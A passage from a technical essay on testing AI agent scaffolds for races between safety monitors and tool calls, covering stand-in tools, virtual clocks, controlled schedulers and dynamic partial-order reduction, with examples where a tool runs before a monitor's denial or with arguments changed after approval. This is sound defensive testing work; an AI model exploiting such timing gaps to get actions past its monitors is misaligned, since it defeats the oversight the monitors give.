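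Testing whether the monitors reject every unsafe call is harder, since nobody can list every unsafe call. Ferrando tried all 1,554 sequences of up to four events, using six event types, and compared one monitor's verdict with a separately written checker's at every step. The two agreed in all 5,910 comparisons. This test covers only short histories, so Ferrando added 35 cases that varied the ages of an approval and a saved checkpoint around the monitor's limits.

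It also helps to remove a monitor and confirm that the test then fails. Ferrando ran an incident-response agent through seven scripted paths, with six unsafe requests and 28 safe ones. All six unsafe requests ran when there were no monitors, two ran when either of the two monitors was used alone, and none ran when both were used. All 28 safe requests went through in every configuration.

Each approval must belong to a particular call or task. In another experiment, Ferrando erased the labels that tied events to incidents, and the monitor accepted an approval for incident A as permission to send a report on incident B. A test with only one incident could not have revealed this error.

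These experiments made requests one at a time, so they give no evidence about the assumption that matters most for races. Ferrando leaves concurrent checking and release to future work.

### Allowed actions must eventually run

A scaffold that blocks everything satisfies the safety property perfectly. One of Ferrando's configurations came close to this by accident. Its monitor could see the reporting tool but not the separate tool that recorded approvals, so it blocked all six unsafe reports and both legitimate ones. Tests therefore need a second property, eventual progress:

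*If a call receives its allow verdict before the scaffold's timeout, and no deny verdict, its effect eventually appears in the trace.*

The harness should make its stand-in tools succeed every time and exempt calls that the user cancels. Otherwise, an effect could be missing because a tool failed or the user cancelled the call, rather than because of a bug.

Races can also stop an agent from making progress. Suppose a monitor waits for the latest message to appear in the transcript file, but the scaffold writes that message only after it has the monitor's verdict. Each waits for the other, and the call never runs. If the scaffold writes the file first, everything works, so ordinary tests can miss this deadlock just as they can miss a late denial.

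Monitors that retain violations cause another kind of blockage. Ferrando separates attempts from effects: a rejected request belongs in the audit history but has changed nothing. A monitor for the rule "the agent never makes an unapproved request" stays in violation permanently after one attempt, so a scaffold that blocks on any violation will refuse every later call. A developer may want that for a task that should end at the first offence. Otherwise, a better monitor checks whether the current request is acceptable given what has actually happened. Resetting the monitor after each rejection is a poor remedy, because the reset can erase approvals and revocations that later decisions depend on. The test sends a forbidden call followed by an allowed one, and passes only if there is exactly one effect.

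Testing that an effect eventually happens is hard, because a missing effect could always arrive just after the test stops waiting. A harness that controls the clock can detect when no task is ready to run and no timer is pending. Nothing further can happen at that point, so a missing effect will stay missing. async-solipsism's *A solipsist event loop* describes a Python event loop that raises an error in this situation instead of hanging. A scaffold with a recurring timer, such as one for regular status messages, never becomes idle, so the developer has to pick a limit, such as one simulated hour.

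### Replacing the model

The harness runs the scaffold's real code and replaces what surrounds it, starting with the model. A hosted model's reply to the same prompt can vary even at temperature 0, which is supposed to remove randomness. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) attributes this to floating-point rounding and the way servers batch requests. If the model requests a different tool on the second run, the test can't repeat the order of events from the first.

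A scripted stand-in for the model is enough for most race tests. It replies to the first request with the tool call the test needs, and to any later request with a closing message. A script also makes it easy to request two tool calls at once, or a call that a well-behaved model would seldom make.

Recordings are more realistic. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) records an agent's model calls, tool calls and routing decisions, then replays some of them from the record while running the rest with new code. Chawla and Koul tested it on six small incidents they built. In one, an agent was asked to sell about $1,000 of a stock but sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000, because the tool treated the dollar amount as a number of shares. The repaired tool refuses such an order.

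A test that replayed the model's reply and ran the tool's code live gave the right result on all six incidents, failing on the faulty tool and passing on the repaired tool and on harmless edits. A comparison test that replayed everything, including the tool's result, failed on all three versions because the tool's code never ran. Chawla and Koul then made 192 small changes to the repaired tools, such as reversing a comparison. Running the tool live detected 51 of the changes, including every one that let the recorded unsafe action through, while replaying everything detected none. A race test needs the same division between what is replayed and what runs live, with the stand-ins placed beneath the scaffold's safety checks so that the checks still run.

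Replaying recorded model replies in a race test can give an agent the wrong reply. Chronicle matches replies to model calls by their order, so if the test makes two concurrent agents call the model in the opposite order from the recording, each can receive the other's reply. Chronicle would not detect the swap because it checks only the number of calls under each name. It also does not capture parallel tool calls.

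*The Log is the Agent* (2026) looks up each recorded reply by a hash of the request, a short fingerprint of its content, so the reply no longer depends on the order of the calls. But changing the order can also change the requests. If a denial arrives earlier than in the recording, the scaffold adds a refusal to the conversation, and the next prompt doesn't match any recorded request. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) notes that a harness needs an explicit rule for unmatched calls and must reset any simulated state between attempts. For a race test, a sensible rule is to return a closing message and record in the trace that the run has diverged from the recording.

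### Tools that only log, and a monitor that obeys the test

Each stand-in tool appends its call identifier and arguments to the log and returns a plausible result. It should store a copy of the arguments. If it stores a reference to the original object, a later change to that object will also change the log, and the test could miss the fault in *changed after approval* or report one that never happened.

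The stand-in also needs a scheduling point before the effect, because a real email tool has to contact a server first, and a denial could arrive in the meantime. This is easy to get wrong in TypeScript with fast-check, a testing library whose scheduler can hold back asynchronous results and release them in different orders. fast-check's *Race conditions* warns that the helper *scheduleFunction* delays only the result, while the call itself starts immediately. If a developer wraps a logging tool in that helper, the effect always enters the log at once, and the test never tries the orders in which it comes later. The documentation includes a recipe for a mock server that also delays the call's arrival. *scheduleFunction* is fine for the monitor, since the test needs to control when the verdict comes back.

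The test sets the stand-in monitor's verdict and delay. Besides allowing or denying a call, the monitor should be able to crash, never respond, return unreadable output, or allow a call and then withdraw the approval. Useful delays make the monitor's response arrive just before or just after another event, such as the tool starting or the scaffold timing out.

### A virtual clock

Testing Copilot's 30-second timeout in real time would take half a minute per run, so trying a thousand orderings of events would take more than eight hours. A virtual clock removes the wait by using simulated time that the test advances. Whenever every task is waiting, the event loop moves the clock to the earliest timer's deadline and continues.

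Several Python libraries do this. With async-solipsism, if a program notes the time, sleeps for 60 seconds and notes the time again, the two readings are exactly 60 seconds apart, but almost no real time passes. The developers of Kopf, a framework for managing server clusters, wrote looptime for the same purpose and run about 7,000 tests in about two minutes.

A virtual clock makes delays exact, so a test can place a denial at 29.999 seconds and again at 30.001. But it produces only the timings somebody thought to test. When two tasks are ready at the same moment, an ordinary event loop still orders them by its own fixed rule.

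### Choosing the next task

Async Python starts new tasks in the order the program created them, as DBOS's *Async Python is Secretly Deterministic* explains. If a test uses stand-ins that don't wait for anything real, every run therefore repeats the same order.

A controlled scheduler replaces the rule. It keeps a list of ready tasks, picks one, runs it to its next scheduling point, and picks again. It records every choice, so a developer who finds a failure can replay the same choices to reproduce it. A large literature covers systematic and randomized ways to choose the next task, all of which depend on this mechanism.

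*seedloop*, an early release by hinanohart, is a simple version for Python that shuffles the tasks that are ready to run with a random generator. The generator's starting number, called the seed, determines every random choice in the run. In the demonstration, one task stores a value, pauses and then marks it as ready, while another pauses once and looks for the mark. Python's ordinary event loop gave the correct result in all 50 runs. With *seedloop*, the second task looked too early under 508 of 1,000 different seeds, and repeating one of those seeds 100 times gave the same failure every time.

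hinanohart's loop can shuffle tasks within a round but can't hold one back for several rounds, which matters for both running examples. Each round runs every task that was ready when the round started, and tasks that pause briefly wait for the next one. If both tasks in *late denial* start together and pause for one round between steps, A1 and M1 always run in the first round, and A2 and M2 in the second. The loop can then produce only four of the six orders. The two it can't produce include M1 M2 A1 A2, the only order that stops the tool.

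In *changed after approval*, no seed will ever expose the fault, because the rewriting step runs in the first round and the critical gap comes between the twentieth and twenty-first rounds. Random delays on the virtual clock solve this by letting one task fall many steps behind another. So does a scheduler that picks a single task each time and leaves the others waiting.

Frontrun, another Python library, offers more ways to choose an order. It can explore the orders systematically, pick them at random, or follow one the developer has written. It handles both threads and asynchronous tasks. Its oracle is a condition that must hold when the tasks have finished. To write an order by hand, the developer names the steps in code comments, then lists those names in sequence. Listing the four steps of *late denial* as M1 A1 M2 A2 would turn that failure into a permanent regression test.

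Frontrun's developers report 46 concurrency bugs in 12 Python libraries, all found by randomly exploring unmodified code. This shows the approach works on ordinary software, although none of the libraries they name is an agent framework. Frontrun's random schedules for threads count individual bytecode instructions, the small steps into which Python translates a program, so they may not carry over to the next version of Python. Its schedules for asynchronous tasks do carry over, because they use the points where the code awaits something.

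For TypeScript and JavaScript, fast-check controls promises, which are objects that represent results not yet available. The test wraps the promises it needs to control, and the scheduler chooses which one to release next, either at random or in a given order. Unwrapped promises keep their usual order, so a test would miss the fault in *changed after approval* if the pause between check and execution came from an unwrapped log message. Older versions also missed some reorderings of wrapped promises, because one function could release tasks before it had collected them all. fast-check (2025) announced a fix for this in version 4.1.0.

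| Library | What it controls | What it leaves uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|
| hinanohart's seedloop (Python) | Order within each round; clock | Real network and file access, threads, subprocesses, signals |
| async-solipsism (Python) | Clock; simulated network connections | Choice of the next task; refuses subprocesses and signals |
| looptime (Python) | Clock | Choice of the next task; thread pools and real input and output |
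| Frontrun (Python) | Order of threads and asynchronous tasks | Steps inside compiled extensions |
| fast-check (TypeScript, JavaScript) | Order of wrapped promises; timers, with a recipe | Unwrapped promises, direct network requests |

No library in the table provides everything needed to test an agent scaffold. In Python, a developer could start with a seeded loop and add the stand-ins. In TypeScript, they could start with fast-check and a test framework's fake timers.

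### What still varies between runs

According to *Repair or Resample?* (2026), a faithful replay of an agent must capture every model response, tool observation, external input and scheduling decision that affects the program's state. *Proof of Execution* (2026) sorts a program's dependencies by how well they replay. A replay can rerun deterministic code and use saved copies of files or databases. The guarantee doesn't cover unpredictable dependencies that nobody captured, and a scaffold has more of these than it appears to.

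Threads often run outside the test's control, because many scaffolds run blocking tools in a thread pool to keep the event loop free. hinanohart's loop lets the operating system schedule those threads. async-solipsism stops the whole loop until the thread finishes, which makes the run repeatable but hides the race, because no denial can arrive while the tool is running. A developer can replace the thread pool with asynchronous stand-ins, or use a testing tool that controls threads. bernat.tech's *Deterministic Multithreaded Testing in Python with blanket* (2026) describes one that wraps Python's locks, events and similar objects so that the test controls which thread proceeds.

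Hook scripts run as subprocesses, so operating system scheduling affects when they finish. For race tests, the harness should use the stand-in monitor in place of the code that launches these scripts. A few separate tests can check that the real scripts start and return readable output. The harness should also replace network calls, because even one forgotten request to a logging service can make the order of events depend on the network again.

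Hash order is easier to overlook. Python stores a set's members according to hashes of their values, and for text it changes those hashes each time the interpreter starts. A scaffold that keeps its monitors' names in a set may therefore start them in a different order in each process, even with the same seed. Setting the environment variable *PYTHONHASHSEED* to a fixed number before starting Python prevents this. Random call identifiers and direct readings of the computer's clock also make runs differ. A virtual clock inside the event loop doesn't fix the clock readings, because it doesn't change what Python's *time.time* returns.

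A harness can check for such leaks by running each seed twice and comparing the full traces. Any difference means the harness failed to control something, and the first differing event is a good place to start looking. *The Log is the Agent* describes a similar strict replay mode. Code that reads the computer's clock passes in permissive mode but fails in strict mode, which identifies the offending event.

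### LogicHunter, a tester with an agent as oracle

The effect log works because the safety property is precise. Nobody has written down such a property for most of an agent framework's behaviour, so *LogicHunter* (Long, Zhao and Wang, 2026) uses an agent as the oracle instead. It tests three popular frameworks, LangChain, LlamaIndex and CrewAI.

LogicHunter first collects each function's source code, type declarations, documentation and examples of its use in real projects. A language model turns these into working test programs, then varies the programs to try unusual but valid inputs. It also adds assertions about the expected result, so a test can fail even if the framework raises no error. LogicHunter generated about 40,000 tests, and about 3,300 distinct failures remained after it removed duplicates and obvious mistakes in the tests.

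A second agent investigates each failure. It reads the documentation and the framework's code, runs small experiments, and decides whether the framework or the test is at fault. LogicHunter reports a bug only if four separate investigations all find the framework at fault. Long and colleagues compared this oracle with simpler ones on 1,000 failures that two developers had classified by hand. Only 28 were real bugs, so treating every failure as a bug was right 2.8% of the time. The agent was right in 91% of its reports and found 72% of the real bugs.

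The search found 40 new bugs. The frameworks' developers confirmed 30 and had fixed 26. Only eight of the 40 raised unexpected exceptions. In the other 32, the framework continued with a wrong result, which is another reason not to use exceptions as the oracle. In the example that Long and colleagues explain in full, LlamaIndex stored the same fact twice because it compared two different kinds of list.

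Long and colleagues have no bug category for concurrency. Eight of their bugs affected workflows and callbacks, with possible consequences such as "inconsistent event state". Some of those could involve the order of events, but they don't identify any as a race. Races are hard for LogicHunter to find because it does not control the order of tasks and it discards every test that passes. A test for a fault that needs an unusual order would normally pass and be discarded. If such a test did fail by luck, the investigating agents might not be able to reproduce the failure.

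An oracle that relies on documentation also treats the framework's documented behaviour as correct. OpenAI's maintainers described the parallel start of guardrail and agent as intended and documented, so LogicHunter's agent could reasonably decide that a tool running before the guardrail finished is not a bug. The tool's effect would still violate the trace property.

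## How does stateless model checking cover every ordering?

A controlled scheduler can run a scaffold's tasks in any order. Stateless model checking uses this to try every order, or at least one from every group of orders that must end the same way. Model checking searches everything a system can do for a state that breaks a rule. The stateless version runs the real program repeatedly without recording the states it has visited.

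### Rerunning the program instead of remembering its states

Traditional model checkers work on a simplified model of a program. They save every state they reach and backtrack when they reach one again. This is impractical for real software because the state of a running program includes all the memory that can influence it, which is too much to save and compare at every step. In 1997, Patrice Godefroid of Bell Laboratories avoided this problem with a tool called VeriSoft, which searches through sequences of steps without storing any states. *Software Model Checking* (Godefroid, 2003) describes the tool in detail.

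VeriSoft's scheduler intercepts the operations through which processes communicate, such as sending a message or waiting for a semaphore. A step is one such operation plus the private computation that follows it, up to the next such operation. The scheduler doesn't need to interrupt private computation, which can't affect any other process. In a program on an event loop, a step is the code between two scheduling points.

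The scheduler runs the program to its end and records at each step which other tasks could have run. It then restarts the program, repeats the recorded choices up to the latest point with an untried alternative, and takes that alternative. For *late denial*, the first run might be A1 A2 M1 M2. The latest point with an alternative is just after A1, so the second run starts with A1 M1. After six runs the scheduler has no untried choices left. It needs to store only the current sequence of choices and the alternatives already tried at each step.

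This saves memory but takes more time. The search doesn't detect when two routes lead to the same state, so it explores everything beyond that state twice. Godefroid measured this repetition on the dining philosophers, a textbook exercise in which processes compete for shared forks. With four philosophers, the program has 708 distinct transitions between states. The plain stateless search executed 386,816, an average of about 546 executions of each. With two of the reduction techniques described below, it executed fewer transitions than a search that stored every state.

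Restarting works only if the program does the same thing whenever the scheduler repeats the same choices. VeriSoft can guarantee complete coverage up to a chosen depth if only the order of the steps and the results of a special operation called *VS_toss* can vary. If a stray thread or an unfixed hash order also changes the run, repeating the same choices may lead to a different state, and the search can no longer guarantee coverage or reproduce failures.

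*VS_toss(n)* returns a whole number from 0 to *n*, and the search tries every one. A scaffold test can use the same method to choose how its stand-in monitor behaves, with 0 for allow, 1 for deny, 2 for a crash and 3 for no answer. Each such choice multiplies the number of cases to search. Two monitors with four behaviours each give 16 combinations, each with its own set of orderings. Nobody can list every reply a language model might give, so "every ordering" means every ordering for the inputs, verdicts and model replies that the test supplies.

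### When two orders count as the same

Many orders differ only in ways that can't matter. In *Dynamic partial-order reduction for model checking software*, Flanagan and Godefroid (2005) call two steps independent if neither can make the other possible or impossible and, when both are ready, running them in either order leads to the same state. Otherwise the steps are dependent. In practice, two steps are dependent if they access the same object and at least one writes to it. Steps of the same task always count as dependent.

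Two orders are equivalent if swapping neighbouring independent steps can turn one into the other. Researchers call a group of equivalent orders a Mazurkiewicz trace, but we call it a class to avoid confusion with the trace that a test records. All orders in a class end in the same state, so the search needs to run only one order from each class.

In *late denial*, the only shared object that changes is the stop flag, which A1 reads and M2 writes. M1 reads the proposed call, which never changes, and A2 uses a value that A1 has already read. The six orders therefore form two classes, depending on whether A1 or M2 comes first. The tool runs in the five orders where A1 comes first and does not run in the sixth, where M2 comes first.

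In *changed after approval*, the first 19 steps don't touch the arguments. Steps 20 and 21 read them and the rewriting step writes them, so the 22 orders form three classes:

| Where the rewriting step falls | Number of orders | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Before step 20 | 20 | The scaffold refuses the call |
| Between steps 20 and 21 | 1 | The tool runs with arguments that nobody approved |
| After step 21 | 1 | The tool runs with the approved arguments |

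The faulty order was one of 22, and is now one of three.

The oracle also affects which steps are dependent. Suppose a monitor allows a call and later withdraws its approval. The run is correct if the effect comes before the withdrawal and incorrect if it comes after, even when the two steps share no variable. A search that treated the steps as independent might try only the correct order. The harness avoids this if it records verdicts and effects in one shared list, because both steps then write to the same object. With this list, *late denial* has three classes instead of two: the tool runs before the denial, it runs after the denial, or it doesn't run.

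A checker that treats dependent steps as independent can miss a fault, while the opposite mistake wastes some runs. Godefroid warns that defining the dependencies carefully is far from trivial. In a scaffold, the easily missed dependencies involve things outside the program's memory. For example, a task that writes the transcript file and a hook that reads it are dependent, although they share no variable.

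Harmless shared objects cause the opposite problem. If every task adds its token usage to a running total, each addition conflicts with every other, and the number of classes explodes needlessly. Jonsson, Lång and Sagonas (2022), in *Awaiting for Godot*, treat two indivisible additions to the same variable as independent if the program never uses the values they return. A developer whose tool lacks this feature can replace the counter with a stand-in that does nothing.

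### Finding the classes by looking for races

Early reduction methods analysed the source code to work out the dependencies in advance, which fails when the dependencies are determined by data. In Flanagan and Godefroid's example, several threads insert messages into a shared table with 128 slots, and each message's content determines its slot. Code analysis can't predict the slots, so it must treat any two insertions as a possible collision. With up to 11 threads, no collision actually occurs, so a single run covers the whole program. Scaffolds pose the same difficulty, because the file that a tool writes depends on arguments in the model's reply.

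Flanagan and Godefroid's method, dynamic partial-order reduction (DPOR), looks instead at what each run actually did. It relies on a relation called happens-before. One step happens before another if it comes earlier in the run and the two are dependent, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. The method then works as follows:

1. Run the program to its end in any order, and record which task took each step and which objects it touched.
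2. For each step, look back for the latest earlier step by another task that is dependent with it and could have been ready at the same time. Ignore steps that already happen before something the later task did previously, since a chain of dependencies fixes their order.
3. If there is such a step, the two are in a race. Add a backtrack point just before the earlier step, with a note to run the later step's task there. If that task wasn't ready at that point, note a task whose steps led up to the later step or, failing that, every task that was ready.
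4. Return to the latest backtrack point with an untried note, by restarting the program and repeating the choices up to it. Run the noted task and continue in any order.
5. Stop when there are no untried notes.

A tool can use clock vectors to test happens-before with little computation. Each task A has a list with one number for every task in the program. The number for task B is the position of B's latest step that happens before A's next step. To check whether a given step of B happens before A's next step, the tool compares that step's position with B's number in A's list.

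If the first run of *late denial* is A1 A2 M1 M2, the search checks the earlier steps for a race with M2 before M2 runs. M1 belongs to the same task and A2 is independent of M2, but A1 read the flag that M2 is about to write. The monitor's clock vector holds 0 for the agent's task, because nothing the agent did affects the monitor. A1's position, 1, is greater than 0, so A1 and M2 race. The search adds a backtrack point before A1 and tries the monitor's task there. This gives M1 M2 A1 A2, the order in which the tool doesn't run.

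Once the developer has repaired the scaffold so that the agent's task has to wait for the verdict, A1 can't start until M2 has finished. The two steps are still dependent, but they can't be ready at the same time. There is no other order to try, so one run covers the program.

For *changed after approval*, suppose the first run takes steps 1 to 21 and then the rewriting step, W. The latest step that conflicts with W is 21, so the second run is 1 to 20, W, 21, which is the faulty order. In that run, the latest step before W that conflicts with it is 20, so the third run puts W between 19 and 20, and the scaffold refuses the call. No earlier step touches the arguments, so the search ends after three runs. In each run, the search needs to consider only the latest conflicting step, because reversing that race reveals the next one.

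Flanagan and Godefroid proved that this search finds every deadlock and every violated assertion, as long as all the program's runs end.

### Avoiding repeated classes

DPOR tries every class at least once, but it may try some more than once. In the run M1 M2 A1 A2, the steps M2 and A1 are again in a race, so the search also tries running the agent's task right after M1. That produces M1 A1 A2 M2, which is in the same class as the first run, so the search has now made three runs for two classes.

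The waste can be much worse. Suppose the search of *changed after approval* starts with W and picks W whenever it has a free choice. The first run is W followed by steps 1 to 21. W and step 20 are in a race, so the search tries the agent's task first, takes step 1, and then picks W again. This run has the same race, so the next one takes steps 1 and 2 before W, and so on. The search goes through all 22 orders, which is no better than trying them blindly.

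Sleep sets prevent this. Once the search has finished with a task at some point in a run, it puts that task to sleep there. In later runs from the same point, the task stays asleep until a dependent step runs. In the example, W goes to sleep after the first run and stays asleep through steps 1 to 19. Step 20 wakes it, and the search then tries it after step 20 and after step 21, for three runs in all. In *late denial*, the agent's task sleeps while M1 runs, so the search must continue with M2 and finishes after two runs.

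Sleep sets stop the search from completing two equivalent runs, but it can still start a redundant run and have to abandon it when every ready task is asleep. *Optimal Dynamic Partial Order Reduction* (Abdulla, Aronis and colleagues, 2014) presented the first algorithm proved never to start such a run. It makes exactly one run for each class of equivalent runs.

The algorithm is more selective than older ones about which tasks to try at each point. In one of the paper's examples, one process writes a shared variable, and two others each read a private variable and then the shared one. The writer could be a monitor that sets a stop flag, and the readers could be two tools that prepare their work and then check the flag. The possible orderings fall into four classes. Older algorithms try a *persistent set* of tasks at each point, chosen so that nothing the remaining tasks do can interfere with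 it. If the first run starts with the monitor, that set has to contain all three tasks, and the search begins at least five runs to cover the four classes.

Abdulla and colleagues showed that a smaller *source set* is enough. In this example, it contains the monitor and one of the tools. Any run that starts with the second tool's private preparation is equivalent to one that starts with the first tool's, so the search can skip runs that start with the second tool and needs only four runs.

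Source sets alone don't remove every abandoned run. When basic DPOR reverses a race, it records only which task to run next, though the reversal may need a particular series of steps. The search can take different steps and reach a point where every task it could run is asleep, so it has to abandon the run. The optimal algorithm stores the whole series in a structure called a wakeup tree. In tests on programs written in Erlang, a language built around message passing, the trees added no more than 10% to the running time, even where there were few or no abandoned runs to prevent.

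"Optimal" refers only to the number of runs per class, and the number of classes can grow exponentially. In *Parsimonious Optimal Dynamic Partial Order Reduction*, Abdulla, Atig and colleagues (2024) tested a program based on Linux's reader-writer locks. It had 99,442 classes with six threads, 829,168 with seven and 6,984,234 with eight, so each extra thread multiplied the number of classes by about eight.

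Their own algorithm, POP, deals with a different weakness. The 2014 algorithm saves the sequences that it still has to explore, and in the worst case its memory use grows exponentially. POP explores each reversed race immediately instead of saving it for later. It skips a race if another run already leads to the reversed order, and it describes the sleeping sequences with a compact rule instead of listing them. Its memory use grows only polynomially with the length of the longest run. The 2024 tests also included TruSt, a rival optimal algorithm that represents each run as a graph:

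| Test program | Runs needed | 2014 algorithm | TruSt | POP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *poke*, size 20 | 2,366,924 | 4,357 s, 22,383 MB | 4,502 s, 90 MB | 2,009 s, 90 MB |
| *lastzero*, size 20 | 6,029,312 | 1,829 s, 8,883 MB | 152 s, 85 MB | 786 s, 84 MB |
| *length-param*, two threads with very long runs | 4 | 1.1 s, 441 MB | 1,413 s, 389 MB | 0.9 s, 343 MB |

TruSt was five times as fast as POP on *lastzero*. But a scaffold test with a few tasks and long runs most resembles the last row, where TruSt was by far the slowest. These are all compiled C programs, and POP completed more than a thousand runs of *poke* per second. If one run of a Python scaffold takes 10 milliseconds, the same 2.4 million runs would take about six and a half hours. Keeping the number of tasks small reduces testing time far more than choosing the best algorithm does.

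Merging classes also reduces the number of runs. *Data-Centric Dynamic Partial Order Reduction* (Chalupa, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2018) treats two runs as equivalent if every read receives its value from the same write. In the paper's smallest example, two processes each write a variable and then read it. This program has four of the usual classes. In two of them each process reads back its own value, so those two merge and three classes remain. *Stateless Model Checking under a Reads-Value-From Equivalence* (Agarwal, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2021) mainly compares the values that are read, which can merge more classes. One eight-step program has 98 classes by the usual definition, nine if the search compares which write each read sees, and one under the 2021 definition.

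However, the search must then determine whether any real order of steps could produce a given combination of reads, and this problem is NP-hard in general (no known method solves all cases quickly). Neither running example would benefit. In *late denial*, the agent reads the flag as either clear or set, and in *changed after approval*, the three classes already differ in what steps 20 and 21 read.

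### Why event loops need their own reduction

Most of these algorithms were designed for threads that share memory. A tool that models only threads and locks treats every pair of jobs on an event loop as dependent, because all the jobs compete for the same thread. *Late denial* then has six classes again, and *changed after approval* has 22.

*Tailoring Stateless Model Checking for Event-Driven Multi-Threaded Programs* (Abdulla, Atig and colleagues, 2023) describes a handler as a thread that takes messages from a mailbox and finishes processing each one before it starts another. If *n* threads each send a handler one message and the messages are independent, a standard search tries all *n*! orders, although one would be enough.

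The 2023 algorithm, Event-DPOR, compares what the messages do to shared variables and ignores that they use the same handler. The hard part is reversing a race between two messages, because a handler can't stop halfway through one to process the other. Suppose the first message writes *x* and then *y*, and the second reads *x* and then *y*. An ordinary algorithm would detect two races and try to reverse each separately. But the second message can't read the old *y* after reading the new *x*, because one message has to finish before the other starts. Event-DPOR therefore reverses only the first conflict between two messages, which moves the second message ahead of the first.

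Abdulla and colleagues compared Event-DPOR with the optimal algorithm for threads, using locks to imitate the handlers. The figures are the numbers of runs:

| Test program | Optimal algorithm for threads | Event-DPOR |
|---|---|---|
| *plb*, size 8: tasks that don't conflict | 2,027,025 | 1 |
| *prolific*, size 9: messages with increasing numbers of reads and writes | 362,880 | 510 |
| *consensus*, size 4: nodes agree on a value | 331,776 | 50,625 |
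| *buyers*, size 7: buyers share the price of an item | 5,040 | 5,040 |

In the last row, there were no runs to save, so both algorithms made the same number, but Event-DPOR took 4.0 seconds and the other took 2.5. That extra time is a small drawback for a scaffold, where many jobs (progress messages, separate file searches, log entries) don't affect one another.

Event-DPOR covers every class for any event-driven program whose runs end. The proof that it never repeats a class applies only if messages that share a handler access the same variables in the same sequence, whatever the other tasks do. A scaffold breaks this condition whenever it uses a verdict to decide whether to run a tool. This limit may matter little in practice, because in the published tests the algorithm repeated no class even in programs that broke the condition. Checking whether a planned run is redundant is also NP-hard,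 but a series of quick checks gave an answer every time.

A more practical difference is that Event-DPOR assumes a handler can take its messages in any order, while Python's event loop generally takes jobs in the order they became ready. The assumption suits replies from a model, a monitor and a remote tool, which can arrive in any order. But when a single function schedules two jobs one after the other, the search could report a failure that the real loop would never produce. The developer has to check whether a reported order is possible, although a safety check that depends on the loop's queueing order is fragile anyway.

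These algorithms are not yet easy to apply to agent software. Event-DPOR is an extension of Nidhugg, a checker for C and C++ programs. Abdulla and colleagues tried one other event-driven checker, R4, for comparison, but it did not work and had not been updated since 2016. For Python, Frontrun can explore orders systematically. For tests as small as the two running examples, a developer can try every order, since 22 runs at 10 milliseconds each take less than a quarter of a second.

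### Loops, retries and programs that never end

All of these searches need runs that end, but scaffolds contain many loops. Suppose that the agent's task keeps reading the stop flag until a verdict arrives. It could read the flag any number of times before then, and each number of reads is a separate class, so the search never finishes. The usual remedy is to limit the number of loop iterations. Jonsson and colleagues point out that this can hide failures that need more iterations, while a high limit often makes the search too slow.

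One tool detects loop rounds that have no effect, such as reading a flag, finding it clear and trying again. It replaces the loop with a single step that can't run until the condition holds, so the search doesn't have to consider how many times the task checked the flag. For a parallel sorting program built from many such waits, this reduces the number of runs from exponentially many to one. The replacement also helps the tool recognise a task that would wait forever. A developer can make the same change by hand, by having the agent's task wait for a signal from the monitor instead of checking a flag repeatedly.

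Retries are harder because each one has an effect, such as sending another request, increasing a counter and perhaps lengthening the next delay. The developer has to set a limit, and a test that allows two retries can't reveal a fault that appears on the third. Lowering the scaffold's own retry limit for the test is better than cutting the run off from outside, because the test then also runs the code that handles the last failed attempt and determines whether the scaffold fails open.

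Some programs are meant to run indefinitely, so a stateless search has to cut them off at an arbitrary length. Trimananda, Luo and colleagues (2021) studied one such kind of program, smart-home apps, in *Stateful Dynamic Partial Order Reduction for Model Checking Event-Driven Applications*. These apps react to events for as long as the system is on. In one pair, the first app unlocks the door when it detects smoke, and the second locks the door when someone leaves the house. If someone leaves during a fire, the second app locks the door that the first app unlocked.

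Trimananda and colleagues did store the program's states, so that the search could stop when it reached one again. Simply combining this with DPOR can miss failures. Suppose two tasks each take a step and bring the program back to a state it has already reached in this run. If the search stops there, it may never run a third task that would have caused a failure together with the first. Their rule therefore lets the search stop at such a state only after every event that was ready along the way has run at least once. With this reduction, the checker finished 69 pairs of apps that it previously could not, and the search was seven times faster on average. The method needs a checker that can save and compare the program's whole state, which is difficult for a scaffold with open connections and files.

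### Trying the simplest orders first

Even with the best reduction, a search may have more classes than a developer has time to test, so it matters which orderings run first. Depth-first search is a poor choice because it repeatedly varies the end of the first run before changing anything near the beginning.

Musuvathi and Qadeer (2007), in *Iterative context bounding for systematic testing of multithreaded programs*, proposed starting with the orders that have the fewest context switches. A context switch occurs when one task pauses and another continues. The search then raises the limit by one switch and repeats this until time runs out. It makes sense to count only preemptions, which are switches away from a task that could have continued, because when a task has to wait for a network reply, the scheduler must run something else.

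For five tasks of ten steps each, none of which ever has to wait, a limit on preemptions shrinks the search enormously:

| Preemptions allowed | Number of orders |
|---|---|
| 0 | 120 |
| 1 | 10,920 |
| 2 | 588,720 |
| No limit | About 4.8 × 10³¹ |

With no preemptions, each task runs from start to finish, so five tasks can run in 5! = 120 orders. One preemption cuts one of the five tasks at one of nine places, which gives 45 possible cuts, each leaving six pieces to arrange. Half of the 6! arrangements keep the two parts of the cut task in the right sequence, which leaves 360. In 120 of those, the two parts are next to each other, so there is no preemption. The remaining 240 arrangements for each cut give 45 × 240 = 10,800 orders with exactly one preemption, in addition to the 120 with none.

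For a fixed limit, the number of orders grows only polynomially as the tasks get longer. Qadeer and Rehof (2005) proved a related result for simplified programs whose variables are all true or false. Checking such a program takes time polynomial in its size but exponential in the number of uninterrupted stretches the search allows.

A small limit on context switches is useful only if real faults appear within it. According to Bouajjani, Fratani and Qadeer (2007), many concurrency bugs appear after a few context switches. This is plausible because a typical fault involves two tasks and one vulnerable gap. The scheduler only has to stop the first task inside the gap, let the second interfere, and then resume the first, however many steps the tasks take before or afterwards.

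Both running examples fit this pattern. *Late denial* fails with no preemptions, in the order A1 A2 M1 M2. *Changed after approval* needs exactly one preemption to fail, between steps 20 and 21. With a limit of zero, the rewriting step can come only first or last, and the test passes in both cases. A limit of one allows all 22 orders, so it excludes none of them, and only DPOR reduces the number to three.

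The two methods therefore complement each other, and Musuvathi and Qadeer discussed combining them in a companion report, *Partial-Order Reduction for Context-Bounded State Exploration* (2007). A careless combination can miss faults, because equivalent orders may need different numbers of preemptions. In *late denial*, A1 M1 A2 M2 is equivalent to A1 A2 M1 M2, but the first order has two preemptions and the second has none. If the reduction keeps only the first and the limit is one preemption, the search discards the whole class of equivalent orders. It then tries only the order in which the tool doesn't run, so the test passes.

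Some faults need more preemptions than a small limit allows. Suppose a scaffold checks the arguments again whenever they have changed, but after three attempts runs the tool anyway. The fault appears only if another task interferes with every attempt, which takes at least three preemptions. A search with a limit of two would finish without finding it.

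## How likely is a randomized scheduler to find the fault?

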